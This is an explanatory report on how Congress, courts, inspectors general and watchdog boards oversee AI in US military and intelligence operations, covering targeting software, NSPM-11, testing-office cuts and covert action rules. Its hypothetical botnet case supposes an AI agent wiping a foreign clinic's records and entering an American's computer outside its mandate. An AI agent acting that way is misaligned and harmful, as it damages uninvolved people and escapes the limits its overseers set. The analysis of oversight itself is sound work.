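| 10 U.S.C. 396 | Use of an approved cyber capability as a weapon | Within 48 hours afterwards |
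| 10 U.S.C. 484 | Offensive and significant defensive cyber operations | Briefings every quarter |
| War Powers Resolution | Sending forces into hostilities without a declaration of war | Within 48 hours |

Most of these notices go to the armed services and appropriations committees, often in classified form, and arrive after the event. None of these laws requires the notices to include whether AI played a part, so a committee could receive a prompt and accurate notice of a strike without learning that software had proposed the target.

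Besides requiring notice to Congress, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end the fighting after 60 days if Congress has not authorised it, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Presidents of both parties have avoided the limit by reading "hostilities" narrowly. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that bombing Libya did not count, and the Trump administration took the same view in 2025 of its missile strikes on boats it suspected of carrying drugs. Both relied partly on the low risk to American forces. On that reasoning, the more a campaign depends on uncrewed weapons, the easier it becomes for a president to keep fighting without a vote.

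Congress also has trouble reading what it receives. According to Fortune (2026), the number of reports it requires from the Pentagon each year rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Officials who now use AI to write some of these reports say it has greatly reduced the time needed. Using AI may be harmless for a report on warehouse stocks, but a committee reading one on AI weapons would want to know which official had checked the text.

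### Why judges rarely intervene

The Administrative Procedure Act, which people use to challenge civilian agencies, does not cover "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. A 1950 Supreme Court ruling, *Feres v. United States*, bars members of the armed forces from suing the government for injuries connected with their service, so an American soldier hurt by a faulty military AI system would generally have no claim against the government.

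Judges also decline to decide "political questions", disputes they believe the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because officials believed it was linked to Osama bin Laden and to chemical weapons. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States*, because ruling on it would have meant reassessing the president's reasons for the attack. The same reasoning would apply if part of the evidence had come from an AI model.

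Members of Congress have also failed in court. During the 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, a group of them sued under the War Powers Resolution, but the same court later held that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

Courts hear some military matters, including challenges to detention and disputes over contracts. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, got a ruling within months on how the Pentagon had treated it. But a foreign family that loses its home to a mistaken strike has almost no way to bring a case before an American judge.

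### The office portal and the targeting system

The Pentagon is open about how many people use AI for office work. One official, for example, said GenAI.mil had over 2 million users in one week. That figure shows how fast the tools have spread, but not how often they are wrong or who catches the errors. Ordinarily, whoever signs a document is responsible for it. Some of this work may also fall under the White House budget office's rules for civilian AI, because the legal definition of a national security system excludes routine administrative uses such as payroll and personnel management.

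Officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of October 2026.

One of the best-known uses is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. It detects and identifies objects in images and video, and helps commanders find things and direct analysts to unusual activity. The contractor Palantir builds the current targeting software. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude, through the company's partnership with Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. After the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February, *The Washington Post* reported that Maven was using Claude to suggest targets, rank them and provide coordinates. These accounts, which came largely from unnamed people, show that the software was used in these operations,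 but not how often a commander would have chosen differently without it.

The official explanation has been general. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces used AI to sift large amounts of data and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He explained who had the authority to strike, but not how long officers spent on each target, how much of the software's reasoning they could see, or how many of its suggestions they rejected.

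A strike on the first day of the bombing shows why those details matter. A missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed well over 100 people, many of them children. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found US forces responsible and traced the error to outdated targeting data. The reporting did not establish whether Maven or Claude had handled the target. If the school was on an old list of military buildings, the same mistake could have happened without AI, or an AI system could have passed it along faster, and only someone with the logs could tell which.

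In October, the senior minority members of two House committees were still asking for a closed briefing on AI in military operations. Committees may have heard more in private, but no named official appears to have publicly explained to an overseer what the software recommended in Venezuela or Iran and who approved it.

### NSPM-11 and its missing rules

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the military, intelligence and other national security agencies, on 5 June 2026. It immediately rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024, and its associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that banned some uses of AI and required agencies to assess the risks of other uses it considered high-impact and keep an inventory of them. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from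 governance to speed of adoption.

The White House's new *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The accountability paragraph bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Their use of AI must respect the Constitution and Americans' privacy, and "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies shall remain responsible and accountable" for this at every level of command.

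The paragraph meets only part of Bovens's definition of accountability because it identifies who must answer but not to whom. It creates no new reports, inspections or penalties, and a closing clause rules out any right that a person could enforce in court. It also deals mostly with Americans' rights at home. A targeting error abroad comes under the assurance pillar, which requires AI systems to be reliable and to operate within the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the references to rights and privacy as "lip service". Defenders could reply that a presidential memo did not need to repeat that commanders already answer to their superiors and to Congress.

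Much therefore depends on the policy for AI in national security systems. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that the Pentagon chairs, had 90 days to issue it, with reporting requirements. The policy should follow the civilian rules as closely as possible "to the extent appropriate". If the drafters followed those rules closely, a classified targeting system would need realistic testing, an impact assessment, an independent reviewer and a named official to accept the risk. But "to the extent appropriate" lets them leave out any of these requirements.

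The policy was due on 3 September, the same day as the revised Directive 3000.09, but there is no confirmation that it has been issued. NSPM-11 does not require it to be published. A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due the same day. The old rules ended in June, so national security systems went at least three months, and possibly much longer, with no general government-wide AI policy beyond NSPM-11 itself, although the Pentagon's own directives continued to apply.

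### Who is left to do the checking

Written rules need people to apply them, and two Pentagon offices that would do so have shrunk or stayed mostly empty.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after weapons such as the M16 rifle had failed in soldiers' hands. The office oversees realistic testing of new weapons and reports to the secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

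The size of the cut depends on the starting point. The 126 figure is for authorised posts, but 82 civilians were at work before the order. A breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. So the office lost roughly two thirds to three quarters of its civilian posts, then recovered to between a third and a half of the old total.

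The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor stopped work. GAO identified a risk but did not report any faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts.

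In February 2026, the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track buying route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. This may be the most worrying figure for AI, because software and drones that change quickly are natural candidates for the route. Staff feared that the armed services could use it to avoid testing that the law requires. Hegseth has openly defended the general trade-off: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some force, because soldiers can also die waiting for a weapon that is stuck in testing. But it works only if someone finds the faults later, and the testing office is one of the bodies that would do so.

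The Pentagon gave GAO only technical comments on the draft report. By May 2026 the testing office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its work. Then, on 30 July, it removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The department called this "a proactive measure" for operational security. POGO, a watchdog group, found in mid-August that the files were still on the website for anyone who knew the addresses, and posted its own links. Federal law requires an unclassified version of the annual report. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Democratic members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August, but as members of the minority they could not compel him to do either.

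The second office, which had filled only three of its ten posts, deals with Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarised GAO's October report, the council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the programme's 64 planned tasks were still incomplete in April 2026. It also reports that Air Force and Joint Staff officials described problems during the gap that meetings could have helped with.

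The office is also now further from the department's leadership. Its parent, the Chief Digital and AI Office, used to report to the deputy secretary of defence, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy called for an "AI first" force and redefined Responsible AI to include models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military uses, according to GAO.

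The effects may be visible in individual projects. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI principles, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases cannot represent a department with hundreds, and most of the ten organisations had at least begun setting up oversight bodies.

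The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. Yet its AI officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation. GAO (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and some of that report's recommendations were also still open in May 2026. The DoD Office of Inspector General concluded in November 2024 that the department needed to act on AI governance. Two months later President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, along with other inspectors general.

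The Pentagon has been creating new organisations to buy and use autonomous weapons. Hegseth created the post of manager for uncrewed systems by memo (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). At the end of September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and a later memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could make it clearer who answers for these weapons. It would also give the offices that test them more work.

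### Proposals in Congress

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, and from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A panel's approval is an early step, since both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

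A statute would be harder to change than Directive 3000.09, which the secretary can rewrite alone. But requiring human authorisation would have little effect on a system like Maven, where the official position is already that a human decides. An overseer would need to know what the officer saw, what the software suggested and how long the decision took.

### The botnet case: US Cyber Command

Suppose Cyber Command sends the AI agent to clean the infected computers. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 and related rules generally prevent the armed forces from enforcing civilian law, so the command would probably leave the computers in the United States to the FBI and clean those abroad, for which it would not need a warrant. Planners and lawyers would estimate the side effects, and the order would come down the chain of command under a classified presidential policy on cyber operations.

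In a close precedent from autumn 2020, Cyber Command disrupted Trickbot, a botnet run by Russian-speaking criminals, because officials feared it could interfere with the US election. *The Washington Post* reported the operation, citing unnamed officials. Microsoft attacked the same botnet in the same weeks with similar technical aims. Unlike Cyber Command, it had to persuade a judge to issue a court order, and it published the order and an explanation of what it had done.

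Directive 3000.09 would not apply to the agent, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities. The civilian rules that require the FBI to complete an impact assessment would not apply either, because Cyber Command's operational networks are national security systems. The policy ordered under NSPM-11 should cover the agent, if that policy exists and its drafters included operations of this kind.

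Who controls the botnet determines whether Congress is told about the operation within 48 hours. The notice law covers only operations that carry a certain level of risk and target a country, its proxies or a foreign terrorist group. Because the targets include hospital systems, the estimated side effects could easily reach that level. If the criminals work for a foreign government, the defence committees should get a written notice. If they are ordinary thieves, the operation may appear only in the next quarterly briefing. The law that requires notice of cyber weapons might not help, because a tool that deletes malware may not count as a weapon.

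Suppose the agent misidentifies a file and wipes the patient records of a clinic abroad. The commander can suspend the operation at once, and the agent's log should record what happened. Cleared investigators can read the log, and so can the inspector general and the committees if they ask. A court-martial is unlikely unless somebody ignored an order or skipped a test. The clinic receives no notice and has no unsealed court papers to consult, and the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover damage abroad. The military can pay for some harm its forces cause overseas outside combat under the Foreign Claims Act, but the clinic would first have to find out that American forces were responsible.

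## Who checks an intelligence agency?

Two committees of Congress, working in private, do most of the outside checking of American intelligence agencies. Judges, journalists and people harmed by the agencies rarely learn enough to help. An agency may secretly interfere in another country's affairs only if the president first approves the operation in writing and, in most cases, tells Congress before it begins.

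### Where the permission comes from

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, is the main set of rules that US intelligence agencies share. It assigns work to each agency. For example, the NSA intercepts communications, and the CIA carries out covert action unless the president picks another agency. The order also limits what the agencies may collect, keep and share about "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, and leaves the details to procedures that the attorney general approves. A president can rewrite the order without Congress's approval, and the NSA does much of its collection outside the United States under the order alone.

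Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, an agency that wants to tap a suspected spy's phone inside the United States must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or works for one. The Chief Justice picks the court's 11 members from sitting federal judges. They work in secret and usually hear only the government's side, although since 2015 they have been able to appoint an outside lawyer or technical expert when a case raises a new question.

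In 2008 Congress added Section 702, allowing the agencies to target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The court instead reviews the programme's rules. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. The lapse did not end the collection, because the court had already approved it through March 2027, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explained.

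The surveillance court has no say over covert action, which has its own statute.

### How a finding works

A hidden operation counts as covert action only if it is meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) traces the rules on covert action to the 1970s. When President Eisenhower had the CIA organise the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, no law required him to tell Congress. Newspapers later exposed secret programmes in Southeast Asia and CIA spying on antiwar activists at home. In 1974 Congress barred spending on covert action unless the president had first issued a finding. It tightened the procedure in 1991, after the Reagan administration had secretly diverted money from arms sales to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua.

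Under the current statute, 50 U.S.C. 3093, the president must determine in a written finding that a covert operation supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first, but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an operation that has already happened, so a president cannot use one to protect officials who acted on their own. It also cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any American statute, though this ban does not mention international law.

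The finding must list every government body that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will be involved. Contractors do not count as outsiders, so the finding need not mention a company that supplies an AI model under contract.

The president must then report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit this notice to eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each committee, and the two parties' leaders in each chamber. The other committee members get a general description. After 180 days, the president must either give all members access to the finding or explain why it has to stay restricted, according to the Congressional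 Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The statute also allows operations without advance notice, provided the president gives reasons and informs the committees "in a timely fashion", though Congress never defined "timely".

If the operation changes significantly, for example because it now risks lives or costs much more, the president must report the change too. The committees cannot veto a finding, but they can object in private and try to cut off the operation's funding.

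The statute also prohibits covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. If the CIA secretly used AI to write English-language posts for readers in Lagos, some Americans would see them too, but the operation would not violate this prohibition unless the CIA also intended to reach Americans.

Spying that only collects information does not require a presidential finding. Agency heads must still keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of it, but each agency decides which activities are significant enough to report, and normally reports them within 14 days of that decision. Reportable matters include new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. An AI system that listens to intercepted calls in place of human linguists would arguably qualify, but the agency decides whether it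 does.

### Stricter than the rules for the military

The requirement that the president sign a finding is, in one respect, stricter than any the armed forces face. Advisers used to keep the president's name off the paperwork so that he could plausibly deny knowing about an operation. A president who has signed a finding can't plausibly deny that to the congressional committees, and the finding's list of participants gives them a starting point for questions.

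Congress also hears about covert action earlier than about the Pentagon's secret operations, which are mostly reported after the event, often, as DeVine explains, in a briefing on a larger campaign. Some of those operations look much like covert action, but they need no presidential finding because the statute exempts "traditional military activities". According to the Congressional Research Service, there has been concern in Congress that the Pentagon overused one such label, "operational preparation of the environment", leaving the intelligence committees no chance to examine the operations.

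Advance notice also gives members of Congress a chance to change a president's mind, which a report 48 hours after a strike cannot do.

### Few overseers, and dependent ones

The first argument against relying on overseers is that they can do little with what they learn. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret NSA programme that intercepted communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the programme without consulting staff or counsel, which he was not allowed to do. He could do little else besides keep a copy of the letter, and the public learned of the programme from *The New York Times* more than two years later.

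Members of Congress who know about a problem usually cannot describe it in public either. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. Americans found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls.

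The committees also depend on the agencies for their information. The Senate committee's most thorough oversight was probably its study of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages, but they worked in a CIA facility on a network the agency had set up. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched the part of that network reserved for the Senate staff, and the director apologised. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages that December, but the full report of more than 6,000 pages is still classified.

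For AI, the most serious of these weaknesses may be the lack of outside expertise. A committee that oversees hospitals or banks can invite any computer scientist to testify about a model. But the intelligence committees can show a classified system only to people with clearances, and many of those who understand such systems best work for the agency or sell to it.

A president can sign a finding without reviewing each operation it permits. In 2020 Yahoo News, citing unnamed former officials, reported that President Trump had signed a finding in 2018 that let the CIA conduct a wide range of cyber operations without seeking White House approval for each one. If that is right, the president approved a category of operations and left the choice of targets to the agency.

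### What the public cannot get

The public has no list of AI uses to consult, because intelligence agencies are exempt from the civilian inventory.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to the CIA, but with a large exemption. A 1984 law lets the CIA's director designate "operational files", which record how the agency recruits sources, runs operations and collects information by technical means, and staff generally don't have to search these files when they receive a request. Congress later passed similar laws for the NSA and other agencies. Among other exceptions, the CIA must still search the files when citizens or permanent residents request records about themselves, or when a request concerns possible wrongdoing that the congressional intelligence committees or the inspector general have investigated. Even then, other secrecy rules may block release. An agency can also refuse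 to confirm or deny that it has any records on a subject, which lawyers call a Glomar response.

In court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department must claim it personally, and a judge decides whether to accept the claim, sometimes without seeing the evidence. The Supreme Court set out these rules in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. The widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash wanted the accident report, and the Court let the Air Force withhold it. A daughter of one of the men obtained the report about half a century later. It described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

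The state secrets privilege sometimes ends a case altogether. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, said the CIA had mistaken him for a terrorist, flown him to Afghanistan and held him there for months. A US federal appeals court dismissed his suit in 2007 without ruling on whether this was true, because neither side could argue the case without state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found much of the same account proved and ordered Macedonia, which had handed him over to the CIA, to pay him €60,000.

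A person harmed by an AI system's error would face the same obstacle. To show that a model had confused two people with similar names, the victim would need the model's output, which the agency would have good reason to call secret.

### How an employee can report wrongdoing

Oversight depends heavily on people inside the agency. An intelligence employee who gives classified documents to a reporter commits a crime, whatever the documents show. The lawful route, under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, is to take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse, a breach of law or a false statement to Congress, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward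 the complaint, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow instructions for contacting them securely.

Other rules forbid retaliation, including the removal of a security clearance. Employees can appeal to inspectors general, but they generally cannot sue.

In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, did not forward it within seven days. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, the House demanded it, and the resulting inquiry led to Trump's impeachment. The procedure worked, but only because Atkinson persisted. Trump dismissed him in April 2020.

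An employee worried about an AI system may also find that its poor performance doesn't break any law. "Urgent concern" covers serious or flagrant problems, and an analyst's suspicion that a model invents sources may not count.

### What is known about AI at the CIA and the NSA

Most of what the public knows about the CIA's use of AI comes from speeches. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgements, edit analysts' work and check it against the agency's standards. He said officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, an apparent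 reference to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

In June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, described a reorganisation in which a new Directorate of Mission Systems runs data and cybersecurity, and offensive hacking has moved to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, now a top-level mission centre. A faster purchasing procedure, which the CIA (2026) announced in February, had already led to nearly 400 acquisitions. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* quotes Ratcliffe as saying "We're going to take smart risks," but he did not say who decides which risks qualify.

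The NSA has said less. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) lists it with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency among those reorganising to adopt AI quickly. Most of the specific news about the NSA concerns its work with Anthropic's Mythos and came from reporters' sources.

Until June 2026, these agencies had public rules for AI in national security systems. The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, of October 2024, prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not intentionally use AI to:

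- profile or track people solely because they had exercised their legal rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or similar traits;
- infer a person's emotions from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason;
- infer a person's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
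- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning its readers;
- remove the human from actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

Some of these bans added little, because using AI to do something unlawful was already unlawful. Others, such as the rule on intelligence analysis, went beyond existing law. That rule was in force throughout 2025, the year of the CIA's 300 projects. Under that rule, readers of an AI-generated report that rested solely on a model's output should have received a warning. Ellis's public remarks, as Defense One reported them, did not address this.

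Agencies had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory of their high-impact systems. Chief AI officers could waive the safeguards for those systems, and the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had to publish the number of waivers every year. Agencies also had to set up procedures for complaints, including anonymous ones. Nearly all of this checking took place within the executive branch, so it did not replace outside oversight, but it created records that people could request.

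NSPM-11, which rescinded the framework, promises to respect the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". EPIC objected that these protections also cover non-citizens in the country. Executive Order 12333, which uses the broader category of US persons, still applies.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House national security lawyer, argues in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* that AI adds a new obstacle to checking secret government. The outer box is the secrecy that hides what an agency does, and the inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning may be unclear even to people inside the agency.

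The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt, examines how AI affects each check in turn. It starts with agency lawyers because in secret work they often do what courts do elsewhere. A lawyer can question an official about the reasons for an operation, but cannot easily learn which factors an algorithm weighed. If a contractor trained the system, the lawyer may not be able to find out whether the training data included anything the government collected illegally. Engineers decide which outcomes the system should favour, and these technical choices can also be legal and political ones.

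Congress has long struggled to oversee secret technical programmes, and Deeks describes it as badly undereducated about AI at least until mid-2023. Many officials also admitted to the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created, that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Judges see few of these cases and tend to defer to the executive. Officials once gave the surveillance court a wrong description of the NSA's surveillance tools because they misunderstood how the tools worked, and those tools were much simpler than today's models.

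The argument is strong because the damage affects all of these checks at once. Ordinarily, if an agency's lawyers approve something they should not have, a committee or a judge may still catch it. But when the lawyers, the committee and the court all rely on the same engineers to explain a system, one wrong explanation can mislead all three.

An AI system may be easier to examine than the secretive agency that uses it. Software can log every input and output, whereas an officer's hunch leaves no trace. A tester can also run the same case a thousand times to see how often the answer changes. These checks show how reliable the answers are, which is often what an overseer needs to know, though they don't reveal why the model gave them. The agency's secrecy can still keep overseers from getting the log.

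In the excerpt, Deeks proposes that lawyers, ethicists, and military and intelligence officers insist on working closely with the engineers who build and test the systems. This needs little money and no legislation. Its weakness is that the lawyers still work for the agency's director, and the engineers who trained the model often work for a company. Elsewhere, Deeks has suggested that Congress borrow from the covert action statute and require presidential approval and notice to Congress for the riskiest national security uses of AI. That would fill a gap, because current law doesn't require a president to mention AI in a covert action finding. But somebody would have to decide which uses are risky enough, and civilian agencies have already shown how easily a system can lose a "high-impact" label. Congressional committees would also need staff who could evaluate the notices.

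### A board with one member

A body outside the agencies could supply that expertise. Just Security's 2024 article *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposed one based on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board has five members, at most three from one party. They can read classified documents, interview officials and ask the attorney general to subpoena outsiders. After the Snowden leaks, the public learned a good deal from the board's reports about how the surveillance programmes worked and whether they were useful.

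As it stands, the board is badly suited to overseeing AI. Its remit is counterterrorism and excludes covert action. In 2023 it had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, one of them a technologist, and only its chair worked full time. Just Security therefore recommended either expanding it or creating a new authority to cover all AI in national security systems, with full-time members, technical staff, and access to training data and test results. The resulting body could recommend that an agency stop using a system, but could not order it to.

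In early 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, a part-time member. As of April 2026 she was still the only member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board needs three members for a quorum. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that without a quorum the board cannot issue its own reports or guidance. Staff can still publish reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024.

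In April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire, a staff report praised the programme and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched the data for information about Americans too rarely. The FBI had made 7,413 such searches in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the more than 57,000 in 2023. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of a single member. Its conclusions could be right, but a board with members from both parties would have had to debate them first.

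LeBlanc and Edward Felten, another dismissed member, sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling while it considered the case. The court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal was apparently still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the members.

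The lawsuit also matters for the AI proposal because, if a president can dismiss board members at will, a new AI board could lose its members just as quickly, however good its staff and access. Congress could reduce this risk by placing the experts in the legislative branch, as it does with the Government Accountability Office, but they would then need the agencies' cooperation to see the AI systems.

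### The botnet case: the CIA

If the CIA sent the AI agent to clean the infected computers, the job would probably go to its Center for Cyber Intelligence. Whether the operation needed a presidential finding would depend on its purpose. If the agent mainly copies data to learn who runs the botnet, that is intelligence collection and needs no finding. If a foreign spy service runs the botnet, CIA lawyers might call the clean-up traditional counterintelligence, which is also exempt. But if the aim is to cripple a network that a hostile government relies on, and to hide the American role, the operation is covert action and needs a finding. If ordinary thieves run the botnet, it is hard to see why the CIA would act instead of the FBI.

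If the president signs a finding, the intelligence committees should learn of the operation before the AI agent enters its first computer, which is earlier than anyone in Congress would hear about Cyber Command's version. The notice would name the agencies taking part but would not have to mention that software, rather than a human hacker, was choosing how to break in. If the president has already signed a broad finding for cyber operations, the committees may get no new notice unless the operation counts as a significant change.

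The answer is different for computers in the United States. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and "internal security functions", and covert action by definition concerns conditions abroad. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, which no presidential finding can override, would also apply if the agency entered an American's computer without permission. The CIA cannot apply for the kind of warrant the FBI would use, so it would have to hand over the list of American machines and leave them alone.

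Telling whether a computer is abroad is harder for an AI agent than for a lawyer. A computer's network address gives only a rough idea of its location, and some owners route their traffic through other countries. A careful agency would instruct the agent to skip any machine it could not confidently place abroad, and to record how it decided. If the agent still entered a home computer in Ohio, the agency would have to consider whether this was an illegal intelligence activity, which the law requires the president to report to the congressional intelligence committees.

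The 2024 framework would probably have presumed the agent high-impact, because that presumption covered malicious software that spreads on its own or rewrites its own code without human oversight in risky ways. The CIA would then have had to test the agent realistically and get an independent evaluation where feasible. Since June 2026, the CIA has had to do this only if the replacement policy or its own internal rules require it.

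If the agent wiped a foreign clinic's patient records, the committees and the CIA's inspector general could demand the log. The director can block an inspector general's investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must tell the committees why within seven days. The clinic would get no notice and would most likely blame the criminals. If it suspected the CIA and asked for records, the agency could refuse to confirm or deny that any existed. If the clinic sued, the government could claim the state secrets privilege.

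## What changed when drone strikes moved between the CIA and the military?

Armed drones are the closest thing to a test of whether the choice of operator matters. Since 2001 the CIA and the armed forces have flown similar aircraft, with similar missiles, to kill people they believed to be terrorists. In Pakistan, Air Force personnel at a base in the United States even flew a fleet of 30 drones under CIA command, according to law professor Robert Chesney's *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (2012). The main difference was who gave the orders, which determined who in Congress heard about a strike and what officials could say publicly. The test is rough because the two operators often worked in different countries and neither published enough for outsiders to compare their results.

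### A transfer that stalled

The CIA began firing missiles from drones in Afghanistan in autumn 2001. Its first known strike away from a battlefield killed six men in a car in Yemen in November 2002, and its campaign in Pakistan began in 2004. The Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which directs elite units such as the Navy's SEAL Team Six, carried out the military's strikes outside Afghanistan and Iraq. Chesney, relying on press reports, describes a 2003 or 2004 order that let JSOC pursue al-Qaeda in about 15 countries. JSOC could kill on its own authority in Afghanistan and Iraq, but needed the defence secretary's consent in Somalia and the president's in Pakistan. By 2011 both the CIA and JSOC were striking in Yemen.

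In May 2013 President Obama issued new rules for strikes outside war zones, and officials told reporters that he wanted the military to take over most of them. The military could discuss its strikes openly, and the CIA could go back to spying.

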